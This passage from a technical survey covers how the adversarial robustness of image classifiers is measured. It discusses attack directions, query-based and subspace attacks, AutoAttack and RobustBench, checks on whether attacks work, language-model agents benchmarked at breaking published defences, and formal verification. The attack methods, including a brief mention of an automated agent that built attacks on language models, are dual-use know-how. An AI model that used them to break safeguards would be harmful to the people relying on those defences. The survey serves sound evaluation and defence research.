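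They found the curvature too difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. The slices looked flat except where boundaries with different classes met. The formula's accuracy also suggests the boundaries were flat enough, but only for ordinary networks. A defence may bend the boundary or, like k-Winners-Take-All, fill the area around a picture with sudden jumps.

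### Many directions can work

A random direction almost never works, but more than one direction does, so the defender can't stop the attacker by blocking a single perturbation. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many directions lead to a mistake, counting only directions at right angles to one another so that none is a combination of the others.

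The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of those directions can have a cosine of at least α. An attacker allowed perturbations ten times as long as the shortest successful one could have up to 100 such directions, while an attacker allowed only twice the shortest length could have at most four. The paper proves that the maximum number of directions can be reached whenever the input has enough dimensions, and shows how to construct them.

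The team tried these directions on MNIST digits, which have 784 values, with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 5.

| Networks | Working directions on the attacked network | Directions that also fooled a second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 |

The most vulnerable digits had more than 200 adversarial directions. Perturbations drawn at random from the space these directions span also fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. A defence that blocked the best direction would still leave the attacker with dozens of others.

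This doesn't make random testing effective, because a typical random perturbation of a digit has only about a quarter of its length within a given set of 44 directions, and the rest is mostly wasted. The allowed length of 5 was also generous. It is more than half the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar picture with a different label, which is less than 9 according to Carlini and colleagues.

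The counts also depend on the search method. On the same fully connected networks, two other methods found averages of only 1.0 and 2.6 directions. Because a search can miss directions that work, even 44 is a lower bound on their number, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Attacks that can change only part of the input

An evaluator could make the search smaller by changing only some of the values. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much this weakens an attack. They ran PGD within randomly chosen subspaces, such as random subsets of the input values, and varied both the number of dimensions m and the budget ε. For an ℓp budget with p above 1, success depended almost entirely on

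ε × (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For ℓ∞, q is 1, so an attacker who can change only a quarter of the values needs four times the budget to succeed equally often. For ℓ2, q is 2, so the same attacker needs twice the budget. When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled the budgets this way, the success curves for different m nearly coincided on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, success dropped markedly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the values.

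We can explain the rule with a linear classifier. Under ℓ∞, changing a random quarter of the values can shift the score about a quarter as much as changing all of them. Under ℓ2, the rule agrees with the result of Fawzi and colleagues. The rule holds less well under ℓ1, where the best attack puts the whole budget on the value with the largest weight, so the attack's effect depends heavily on whether the attacker can change that value.

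The rule also shows why shrinking the search doesn't make exhaustive checking useful. If an attack can change only five random values by up to eight brightness steps each, an evaluator has at most 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, versions of a CIFAR-10 picture to test, which is feasible. But that attack is almost harmless, because it is equivalent to a budget of about 0.013 steps on the whole picture. If the attack can change 307 values, or 10% of the total, it is still dangerous, but there are about 10³⁷⁸ versions to test.

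These results are for random subspaces, and a carefully chosen subspace can be much more effective. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an earlier attack that used local search to choose pixels and often succeeded by changing only a small fraction of them. But the evaluator has to find the right pixels, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five of 3,072 values.

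### The price of a gradient

An attacker with the model's parameters gets the slope of the loss for every input value from one backward pass. An attacker who can only query the model has to measure the slopes, most simply by changing one value slightly, querying the model, and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the value. According to Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, this takes 268,204 queries for a single gradient of Inception v3, an ImageNet network whose input has 268,203 values. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* gives 536,406, because it counts two queries per value, one on either side.

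Most query attacks instead measure the slope along random directions and combine the results, as SPSA does. *AutoZOOM* (2018) replaced value-by-value estimates with averages over random directions for this reason. The geometry from Fawzi and colleagues implies that slopes along k random directions can give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about √(k/d), so reaching a cosine of t takes about t²d measurements. A cosine of 0.19 takes about 10,000 measurements on Inception v3 but only about 110 on CIFAR-10.

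But the attacker doesn't need an accurate estimate of the slope. Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct sign of the slope for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack made the network misclassify more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. If the loss were linear, these signs would have the same effect on average as entirely correct signs with a fifth of the budget, or about 2.6 brightness steps.

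*Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) says that most query attacks need a number of queries proportional to the size of the image. That holds if the gradient estimate must have a fixed accuracy, but a larger image may need a less accurate estimate. With a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the permitted ℓ2 length of the perturbation grows as √d, where d is the image's dimension. If the distance to the boundary stayed the same, the required cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would shrink as 1/√d, and the number of queries would not grow with d. In the real networks described in the previous section, the distance grew with resolution, though more slowly than √d, so the number of queries should grow with dimension but less than proportionally.

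Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES (natural evolution strategies), an existing method that also averages over random directions, is close to the best possible if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But an attacker can use the last gradient estimate as a good start for the next, because gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes. If every 5×5 block of a 299×299 picture shared one slope per colour, there would be 10,800 slopes to measure instead of 268,203. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* uses a related shortcut and repeats a small perturbed patch across the whole image.

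The table compares NES with the attack by Ilyas and colleagues that uses both kinds of knowledge. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per picture, and the averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Average queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ∞ | Average queries, ℓ2 | Failures, ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| With prior knowledge of the gradient | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

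Inception v3 had no defence, but an evaluator who used only NES under ℓ∞ would have found that it withstood attack on 22.2% of the pictures. The true share was at most 4.6%. A limit on queries can thus make a network look more robust than it is, even without masking. These attacks date from 2018, and a year later Carlini and colleagues wrote that attacks needing more than 100,000 queries were not unusual.

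### What repeated searches can show

If a CIFAR-10 classifier is linear, FGSM finds the worst of the 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted pictures in one step, so the number of pictures alone doesn't make the search hard. For a deep network, the difficulty depends on whether following the gradient leads to perturbations nearly as damaging as the worst one.

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Mądry and colleagues, whose 100,000 restarts per picture ended at similar losses. The losses rose quickly and then levelled off, and the end points lay in directions almost at right angles to one another. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random permitted point. Some successful perturbations pointed slightly against the gradient at the original picture, so choosing directions by their cosine with that gradient, as the 2017 count did,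 misses some that work.

Damaging perturbations appear to be plentiful, and PGD appears able to find them from almost any starting point, so it doesn't need to find one particular perturbation among 10³⁷⁸⁰. Later work supports this for some adversarially trained networks, whose accuracy fell little or not at all under stronger attacks by Athalye and colleagues and by Mosbach and colleagues. For such networks, a well-tuned search probably gives a close estimate of the true robust accuracy.

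The restarts can't turn that estimate into a guarantee, because they are only a random sample of starting points. If 100,000 starts all miss a higher peak, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts lead to it. But in high dimensions, even a wide region of starting points can be a tiny fraction of the whole. Suppose every start within a box half as wide as the permitted region in each of 3,072 directions leads to the higher peak. The box fills only one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the permitted region. The isolated higher peaks that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out therefore needn't be narrow for every restart to miss them.

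Similar final losses also don't show that the search is working. If a network's gradients all round to zero, as they can after defensive distillation, every restart stays where it began and ends with a loss close to zero. With clean logit pairing, only a few starts succeeded on some digits, so a handful of restarts could have ended with similar losses and all missed the adversarial examples. Similar losses are therefore evidence of robustness only if the evaluator has other reasons to trust the gradients.

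Since no one can check every perturbation, evaluators rely on guided searches, which can fail for several reasons. The network may be robust, its gradients may be misleading, or the attacker may have run out of queries or made a simple mistake in setting up the attack. Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes, projected gradient descent (PGD) never reached the edge of its perturbation budget, so they were testing a much smaller budget than they had intended. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them.

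## Standard attack suites, evaluation checks and automated attackers

Many misleading evaluations came from badly chosen settings, such as the step size, the loss or the number of restarts. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove those choices. This suite runs four attacks with the same settings on every classifier, so the evaluator supplies only a model, some labelled pictures and a perturbation budget.

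### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The first two attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts PGD's step size during the search. It starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole permitted region. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the search has stopped improving on its best result. After each halving it returns to the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search takes large steps at first and then makes smaller adjustments.

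One version of Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For a picture of a cat with logits cat 4, dog 2 and fox 1, the DLR loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −2/3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the labels nor the loss, because the formula divides out their scale. Large logits alone therefore don't make the gradient of the DLR loss vanish, whereas they did make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish after defensive distillation.

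The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six hand-set versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. Under cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.8% against the hand-set version that was most often the strongest, and 54.0% against Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered accuracy to 48.5%.

AutoAttack aims its DLR version at nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, also tries nine classes and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein chose the four to be as different as possible, so that a defence that happened to defeat one would probably not defeat the others.

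The table shows results for six networks. One uses k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that makes a network's output jump. The others include networks by Mądry and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Wang and Zhang. The last column gives the accuracy under attack that each paper originally reported.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Reported |
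| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

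An evaluator who used only the cross-entropy attack would have judged Pang and colleagues' network highly robust, although two other attacks fooled it on every picture. FAB failed on every picture that k-Winners-Take-All had labelled correctly. The DLR version was the most dependable of the four attacks. Networks' accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best single attack. For each of the other three, the largest gap was between 59 and 89 points.

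AutoAttack counts a picture as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. This is why Wang and Zhang's network has a lower accuracy overall (26.9%) than against the strongest single attack (29.1%).

### How far AutoAttack lowered published results

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that use no randomness, from papers at recent leading conferences. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The exception was a network whose designers had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and the accuracy they reported was only 0.03 points below AutoAttack's.

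Some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, so a drop of a point or two may mean little. The sample also leaves out designers who didn't reply or couldn't supply a model. If their evaluations were worse than average, the study understates the problem.

AutoAttack's estimate for one MNIST network can be checked against a proof. AutoAttack measured 93.96% robust accuracy, and the network's designers had proved that the true value was at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 percentage points. Few networks have such proofs, and this one was trained with a method designed to make them possible.

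### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, in 2020. It uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reported more than 120 models in the ranking. Each entry shows the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack, which may come from a stronger attack than AutoAttack.

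To enter the ranking, a classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, its answers must not depend on random draws, and it must not run an optimisation each time it classifies a picture. These rules exclude the kinds of defence that AutoAttack evaluates least reliably, including thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. As a result, the ranking mostly compares variants of adversarial training.

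Networks in that group have improved substantially. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 study kept 59.5% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the one ℓ∞-trained ImageNet network kept 27.6% at 4/255. Salvatore and colleagues' later study included a CIFAR-10 network with a published AutoAttack accuracy of 71%. Kaufmann and colleagues measured 57.1% for an ImageNet network at 4/255, but their attack may have been weaker than AutoAttack.

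### What a fixed suite misses

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. In the table above, for example, AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy, but the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy almost to zero on both versions they tested.

Randomised defences need a different version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein dropped FAB because it returns points on or next to the decision boundary, where a new random draw easily restores the correct label. They averaged 20 gradients at every Auto-PGD step, and let Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. This version lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests they ran, in one case from 52.8% to 26.3%. It can still be much too weak against a defence with many random steps. Lee and Kim's PGD attack lowered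 the accuracy of the purifier DiffPure almost 17 points further than AutoAttack did.

AutoAttack also treats any wrong top-scoring class as a wrong answer. This is not valid for the defence with dummy classes, and DAWA, an attack that accounts for the extra classes, halved that defence's accuracy. AutoAttack also doesn't check for components that an attacker would do better to replace during the search, such as the CrossMax rule in the multi-resolution defence.

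The suite also covers only some perturbation types. Scionis and colleagues point out that it has no ℓ0 version and that existing rankings don't test robustness to changes concentrated in a few values.

Designers can also easily tune a defence to a fixed public test, even without meaning to. Suppose a designer builds 20 variants of a defence and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack accuracy. That variant may be the most robust, or it may be the one on which AutoAttack happens to miss the most adversarial examples. Readers can't tell which from the published figure alone. An attack that the designer didn't use to choose the variant gives a fairer test.

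### Cheaper and broader suites

One way to improve an attack suite is to focus its computation where attacks are more likely to succeed. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) did this in two ways.

Liu and colleagues first looked at how attacks choose starting points. An existing method changes the picture to increase a random combination of the logits before the main attack begins. On 11 defended networks, they found that the successful combinations weren't evenly spread and that each network had its own bias. For some networks, starting by raising the correct class's score even helped, possibly because the gradients were masked. Their attack records which combinations work in the first round and favours similar ones later.

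Before each restart, it also ranks the pictures by how close they are to a mistake, drops those furthest from one, and uses the saved steps on the rest. Liu and colleagues report lower robust accuracy than existing methods on nearly 50 defended networks, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. Dropping a picture can only make the final estimate of robust accuracy too high. But a defence that hides how close a picture is to a mistake could cause the attack to drop the wrong ones.

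AttackBench instead compares many attacks with one another. It is the benchmark behind Cinà and colleagues' comparison of attack implementations. For each picture, it takes the smallest adversarial perturbation that any attack in its pool has found. These perturbations give the lowest accuracy curve that the pool can produce, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. An attack's score is

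(R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the frontier)

where R is the clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. If R is 800, the frontier's area is 300 and the attack's is 350, the score is 450/500, or 90%.

Scoring attacks one at a time doesn't show which ones work well together. Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) built combinations from seven attacks that search for small perturbations. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds computation to whichever attack improves the combined score most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They used 17 defended networks to choose the combinations and another 13 to test them. The table gives average scores on those 13, calculated from the results for each network.

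| Perturbation type | AutoAttack | Combination with 12,000 queries | Networks on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

Under ℓ2, a combination with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at a single budget. Under ℓ∞, the usual setting for AutoAttack, the two were almost equal. AutoAttack doesn't produce a full curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each network and joined the results with straight lines, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

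A score near 100% means only that an attack comes close to the best result in the pool. All seven attacks follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could weaken all of them, making the best result worse without lowering any attack's score. This problem is rare in adversarially trained networks, such as the 30 in the study. For an unfamiliar defence, AutoAttack's gradient-free component may be more useful than a slightly better average score.

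### Checks on the attack itself

An evaluator can also test whether the attack is working by making comparisons whose results should be predictable. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends several.

An attack with an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to 0%, because the attacker can replace any picture with one from another class. The evaluation of the error-correcting code defence failed a version of this check, at a budget large enough to turn every picture grey. Passing the check proves very little, since an attack that finds mistakes using large perturbations may still miss those that need only small ones.

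An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one, because it can take the same first step and then keep the best point it finds. If it does worse, the step size may be wrong, or the gradient may point in a useless direction after the first step. This check can miss masked gradients, because two attacks that follow the same masked gradient can both fail while the many-step attack still does slightly better.

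A white-box attack should also beat a black-box attack, because it has more information. Pang and colleagues' network fails this check when the white-box attack uses cross-entropy. That attack left 89.5% accuracy, while Square Attack, which is black-box, left 35.8%. This means the white-box attack was weak, but doesn't by itself show that the defence is worthless. In Croce and Hein's study, Square Attack also did better than the three white-box attacks on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied for best on the ninth, yet most of those networks kept more than 80% accuracy.

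An evaluation can also pass this check and still be wrong. Mosbach and colleagues attacked logit squeezing on handwritten digits, and PGD with large steps and a single start clearly beat the query attack SPSA, so an evaluator could have concluded that the gradients were useful. But running PGD with thousands of restarts then removed most of the remaining accuracy.

These comparisons use only final accuracies. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposed six automatic warnings based mostly on what happens during an attack's search.

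| Warning | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| The gradient is missing or zero | The attacker needs a stand-in function or another loss |
| The model's answers vary between runs | The attacker needs to average over random draws |
| The search passed an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point | The software should keep every success |
| The loss was still rising at the end | The attack needs more steps or a larger step size |
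| The attack fooled a stand-in model but not the real one | The stand-in is a poor match |
| The attack failed even with no limit on the perturbation | The loss or gradients are unsuitable |

Fixing the third fault is easy and lowers measured accuracy without extra computation. But a search can trigger none of the six warnings and still stop at a low peak of the loss, because the warnings detect known faults and can't reveal a higher peak that no search has reached.

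### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct way to test an attack is to run it on a problem with a known answer. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) modify the defended network so that every test picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example.

To test an attack, the evaluator keeps the layers that process the picture and replaces the final output layer. The evaluator chooses random points around each picture within the perturbation budget, including some on its edge. The new output layer is trained to give one label to the picture and the inner points, and another label to the points on the edge. Each point on the edge is now an adversarial example, and the evaluator runs the original attack to see whether it finds one. If random search often succeeds on the same task, the test is too easy.

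The designers' own attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. Failing is strong evidence against an evaluation, because the attack missed an adversarial example that was known to exist. Passing is weaker evidence in an evaluation's favour, because an attack that can find a planted example through the defence's layers may still have more trouble finding examples that fool the original output layer.

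### Watching how a search proceeds

It might also be possible to judge robustness from the path PGD takes. Durgule tested this in August 2026 by recording 20-step searches on 3,000 pictures of clothing for each of three small networks. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Measurement | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
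| Robust accuracy at 0.1 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.2 | 8.4% | 68.2% |
| Average cosine between successive gradients at the first step, budget 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

The average final losses of the two adversarially trained networks differed by only 0.05. Durgule concludes that loss curves can't reliably distinguish robust networks from fragile ones, because the two networks had similar curves but a 60-point gap in accuracy. However, the curves came from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies were also similar. The large gap appeared only at 0.2. The comparison therefore shows only the weaker result that attacks at one budget are a poor guide to robustness at a larger one.

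The gradient measurements are more useful. At a budget of 0.1, the two networks were about equally robust, but one network's gradients changed direction far more between attack steps. So for this pair, how smoothly the attack progressed did not indicate how robust the network was.

Durgule found that the step at which each picture first fooled the network separated the three networks most clearly. But when a picture survives all 20 steps, this shows only that PGD failed to find an adversarial example. If PGD missed one because it followed a useless gradient, the picture will look as resistant as one with no adversarial example within the budget.

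### Searching for an adaptive attack

An evaluator who runs these checks still has to design the next attack. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could replace a person who studies a defence and works out how to attack it. Their thirteen cases support this, since attacks reused from earlier defences often failed until somebody changed the loss or removed a component that obstructed the attack.

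Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) challenged part of this claim in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that people build many adaptive attacks from the same parts: a loss, an optimiser and its settings, and a change to the network, such as skipping a layer that hides gradients. Their program searches combinations of these parts for each defence. On 10 of 24 defended networks, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the others, it did about as well or better.

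So a program can make some of the choices that Tramèr and colleagues made by hand, but only from options that people have supplied. It could discover that removing CrossMax helps if its options include removing components, and it could discover DAWA's approach of treating two outputs as the same class only if somebody had added that option. Beating AutoAttack is also a lower standard than matching an expert.

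### AI agents that attack published defences

Language models can read a defence's code and write a new attack, so they don't need a fixed list of attack components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well they do this.

The team began with about 612,000 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 that had public code and presented a varied set of defences against adversarial images. They could run the code from only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations of defences. The other papers' code often depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. The benchmark also includes 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which implement real defences in short, clear code.

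An AI agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and may also receive the paper. It must return altered versions of the pictures within the budget. The benchmark then measures the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's method was sensible. To count successes simply, the team treats a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

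General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The team therefore designed an agent that works in four stages. It writes a program that passes a picture through the defence, makes that program differentiable, tries one gradient step with FGSM, and finally runs a many-step attack. The table shows on how many of the 51 research implementations the agent reached each stage with three of the models tested.

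| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run a picture through the defence | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Many-step attack | 5 | 3 | 11 |

Even the best of these models failed to run 20 of the 51 defences in the required form. Some defences altered the picture in complicated ways. Others gave random outputs, so the agent rejected a correct program because its results didn't match exactly. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

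Other failures had more to do with adapting the attack to the defence. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence masked its gradients and the many-step attack stalled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. Giving a model the paper that had already broken a defence didn't help much.

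A later version of the same study by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models and combined several agents.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many of the research defences. Part of this difference comes from ordinary software work, such as finding the relevant lines in a large program, but an attacker has to do that work too.

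The rule for counting a defence as broken affects these percentages. One network in Croce and Hein's study had 83.1% clean accuracy, and its designers reported 41.4% under attack. That is less than half, so the network would count as broken even on its designers' figures. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues would count as unbroken, because its accuracy under attack was 44.0% and half its clean accuracy is 43.6%. If the benchmark contains networks that really keep more than half their accuracy, no attacker can score 100%, and nobody knows the highest possible score. The team also warns that a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that the published defence is broken, since they may have used simplified versions or poor settings.

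These results date from 2025, and AI models have become much better at programming since then, so 37% is probably too low for the best agents of late 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), an automated research agent produced attacks on language models that were stronger than all the existing attacks they were compared with, although its designers saw no fundamentally new algorithms among them. Breaking many defences may not require new algorithms, because known methods adapted to each defence broke most of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

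## Proofs of robustness as a lower bound

Even when a strong attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation of a given input within the budget changes the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. The gap between these two figures consists of inputs that nobody has certified or successfully attacked, so it is unknown whether the model is robust on them.

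### One network with both bounds

The two bounds were only 0.64 percentage points apart for the MNIST network that Croce and Hein checked against a proof. The gap was wider for a larger network in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between programs that verify neural networks. This network has 3.6 million parameters and sorts small photographs into 200 classes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how the programs did on 200 pictures, with a limit of 100 seconds for each.

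| Program | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided | Range for the robust share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 137 | 38 | 25 | 68.5% to 81% |
| PyRAT | 68 | 35 | 97 | 34% to 82.5% |
| CORA | 0 | 5 | 195 | 0% to 97.5% |

The network and the pictures are the same in every row, so the differences come from the programs. A low certified figure may mean only that the verifier is weak, just as a high accuracy under attack may mean only that the attack is weak. These ranges don't apply to the network's whole test set, because the benchmark's designers removed pictures that a simple method could certify and kept only some of those with known adversarial examples.

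### Why exact verification is hard

Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that an input is robust or produces an adversarial example. It uses the structure of the network instead of trying pictures one by one. Many networks alternate linear steps with a function called a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the verifier chooses which of these two cases applies to each ReLU, the network is linear, and the verifier can quickly find the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget.

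But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have only five inputs and 300 ReLUs, but those ReLUs allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced a verifier that delays choosing a case for each ReLU as long as possible. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

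Katz and colleagues also proved that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed adversarial example is therefore easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

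A small ReLU network can represent any such list. Let each input value lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition above becomes

ReLU(b − a − c)

which is 1 if the condition fails (a and c are 0 and b is 1) and 0 for every other choice of true and false. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes, for each input x,

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network adds up all these terms, and the total can reach zero only if some choice of values meets every condition. The permitted inputs are exactly those within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 from an input whose values are all 0.5. A program that could always decide quickly whether any of them brings the total to zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

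VNN-COMP included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems in a similar way, with up to 100 variables each. Three programs solved them all. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier.

### Interval bounds and branch-and-bound

A relaxed verifier saves time by calculating limits on the network's outputs instead of working out exactly which outputs are possible. If the worst value within these limits gives the right label, the input is robust. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown".

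Suppose the input is a single number x that starts at 0, the budget is 1, and the label is right as long as this score is positive:

score = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The two ReLUs add up to x's distance from 0, so the score never falls below 0.5 and the input is robust. Interval bounds keep only the lowest and highest value of each part. Each ReLU can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the lowest possible score appears to be 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails. This calculation treats both ReLUs as if they could equal 1 at once, which is impossible for any x.

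Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and recalculates the bounds for each one. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the score is also at least 0.5. The two cases cover every permitted input, so the proof is complete. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a form of branch-and-bound, since Reluplex also creates one new problem for each case of a ReLU. In a large network, a verifier may have to split thousands of ReLUs and can run out of time.

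Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. These two lines always add up to 1, so the score is at least 0.5, and the verifier doesn't need to split anything. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2025, combines linear bounds like these with branch-and-bound. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs seem to be converging on this approach.

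Three programs answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of under two minutes per question. In the original work, some of these questions had taken days, and some runs never finished.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 cases for the largest network in the competition, VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those cases allowed the attacker to change only one pixel. On two small transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 125 of 200 CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of one brightness step and left the rest undecided. The designers of the transformer benchmark had already removed the easiest pictures and those that an attack could fool.

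### Networks built to be certified

Designers can also build a network so that certifying an answer costs almost nothing. The Lipschitz constant K of a network is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the highest logit leads the second-highest by a margin M, then no ℓ2 perturbation up to this length changes the label:

certified radius = M / (√2 · K)

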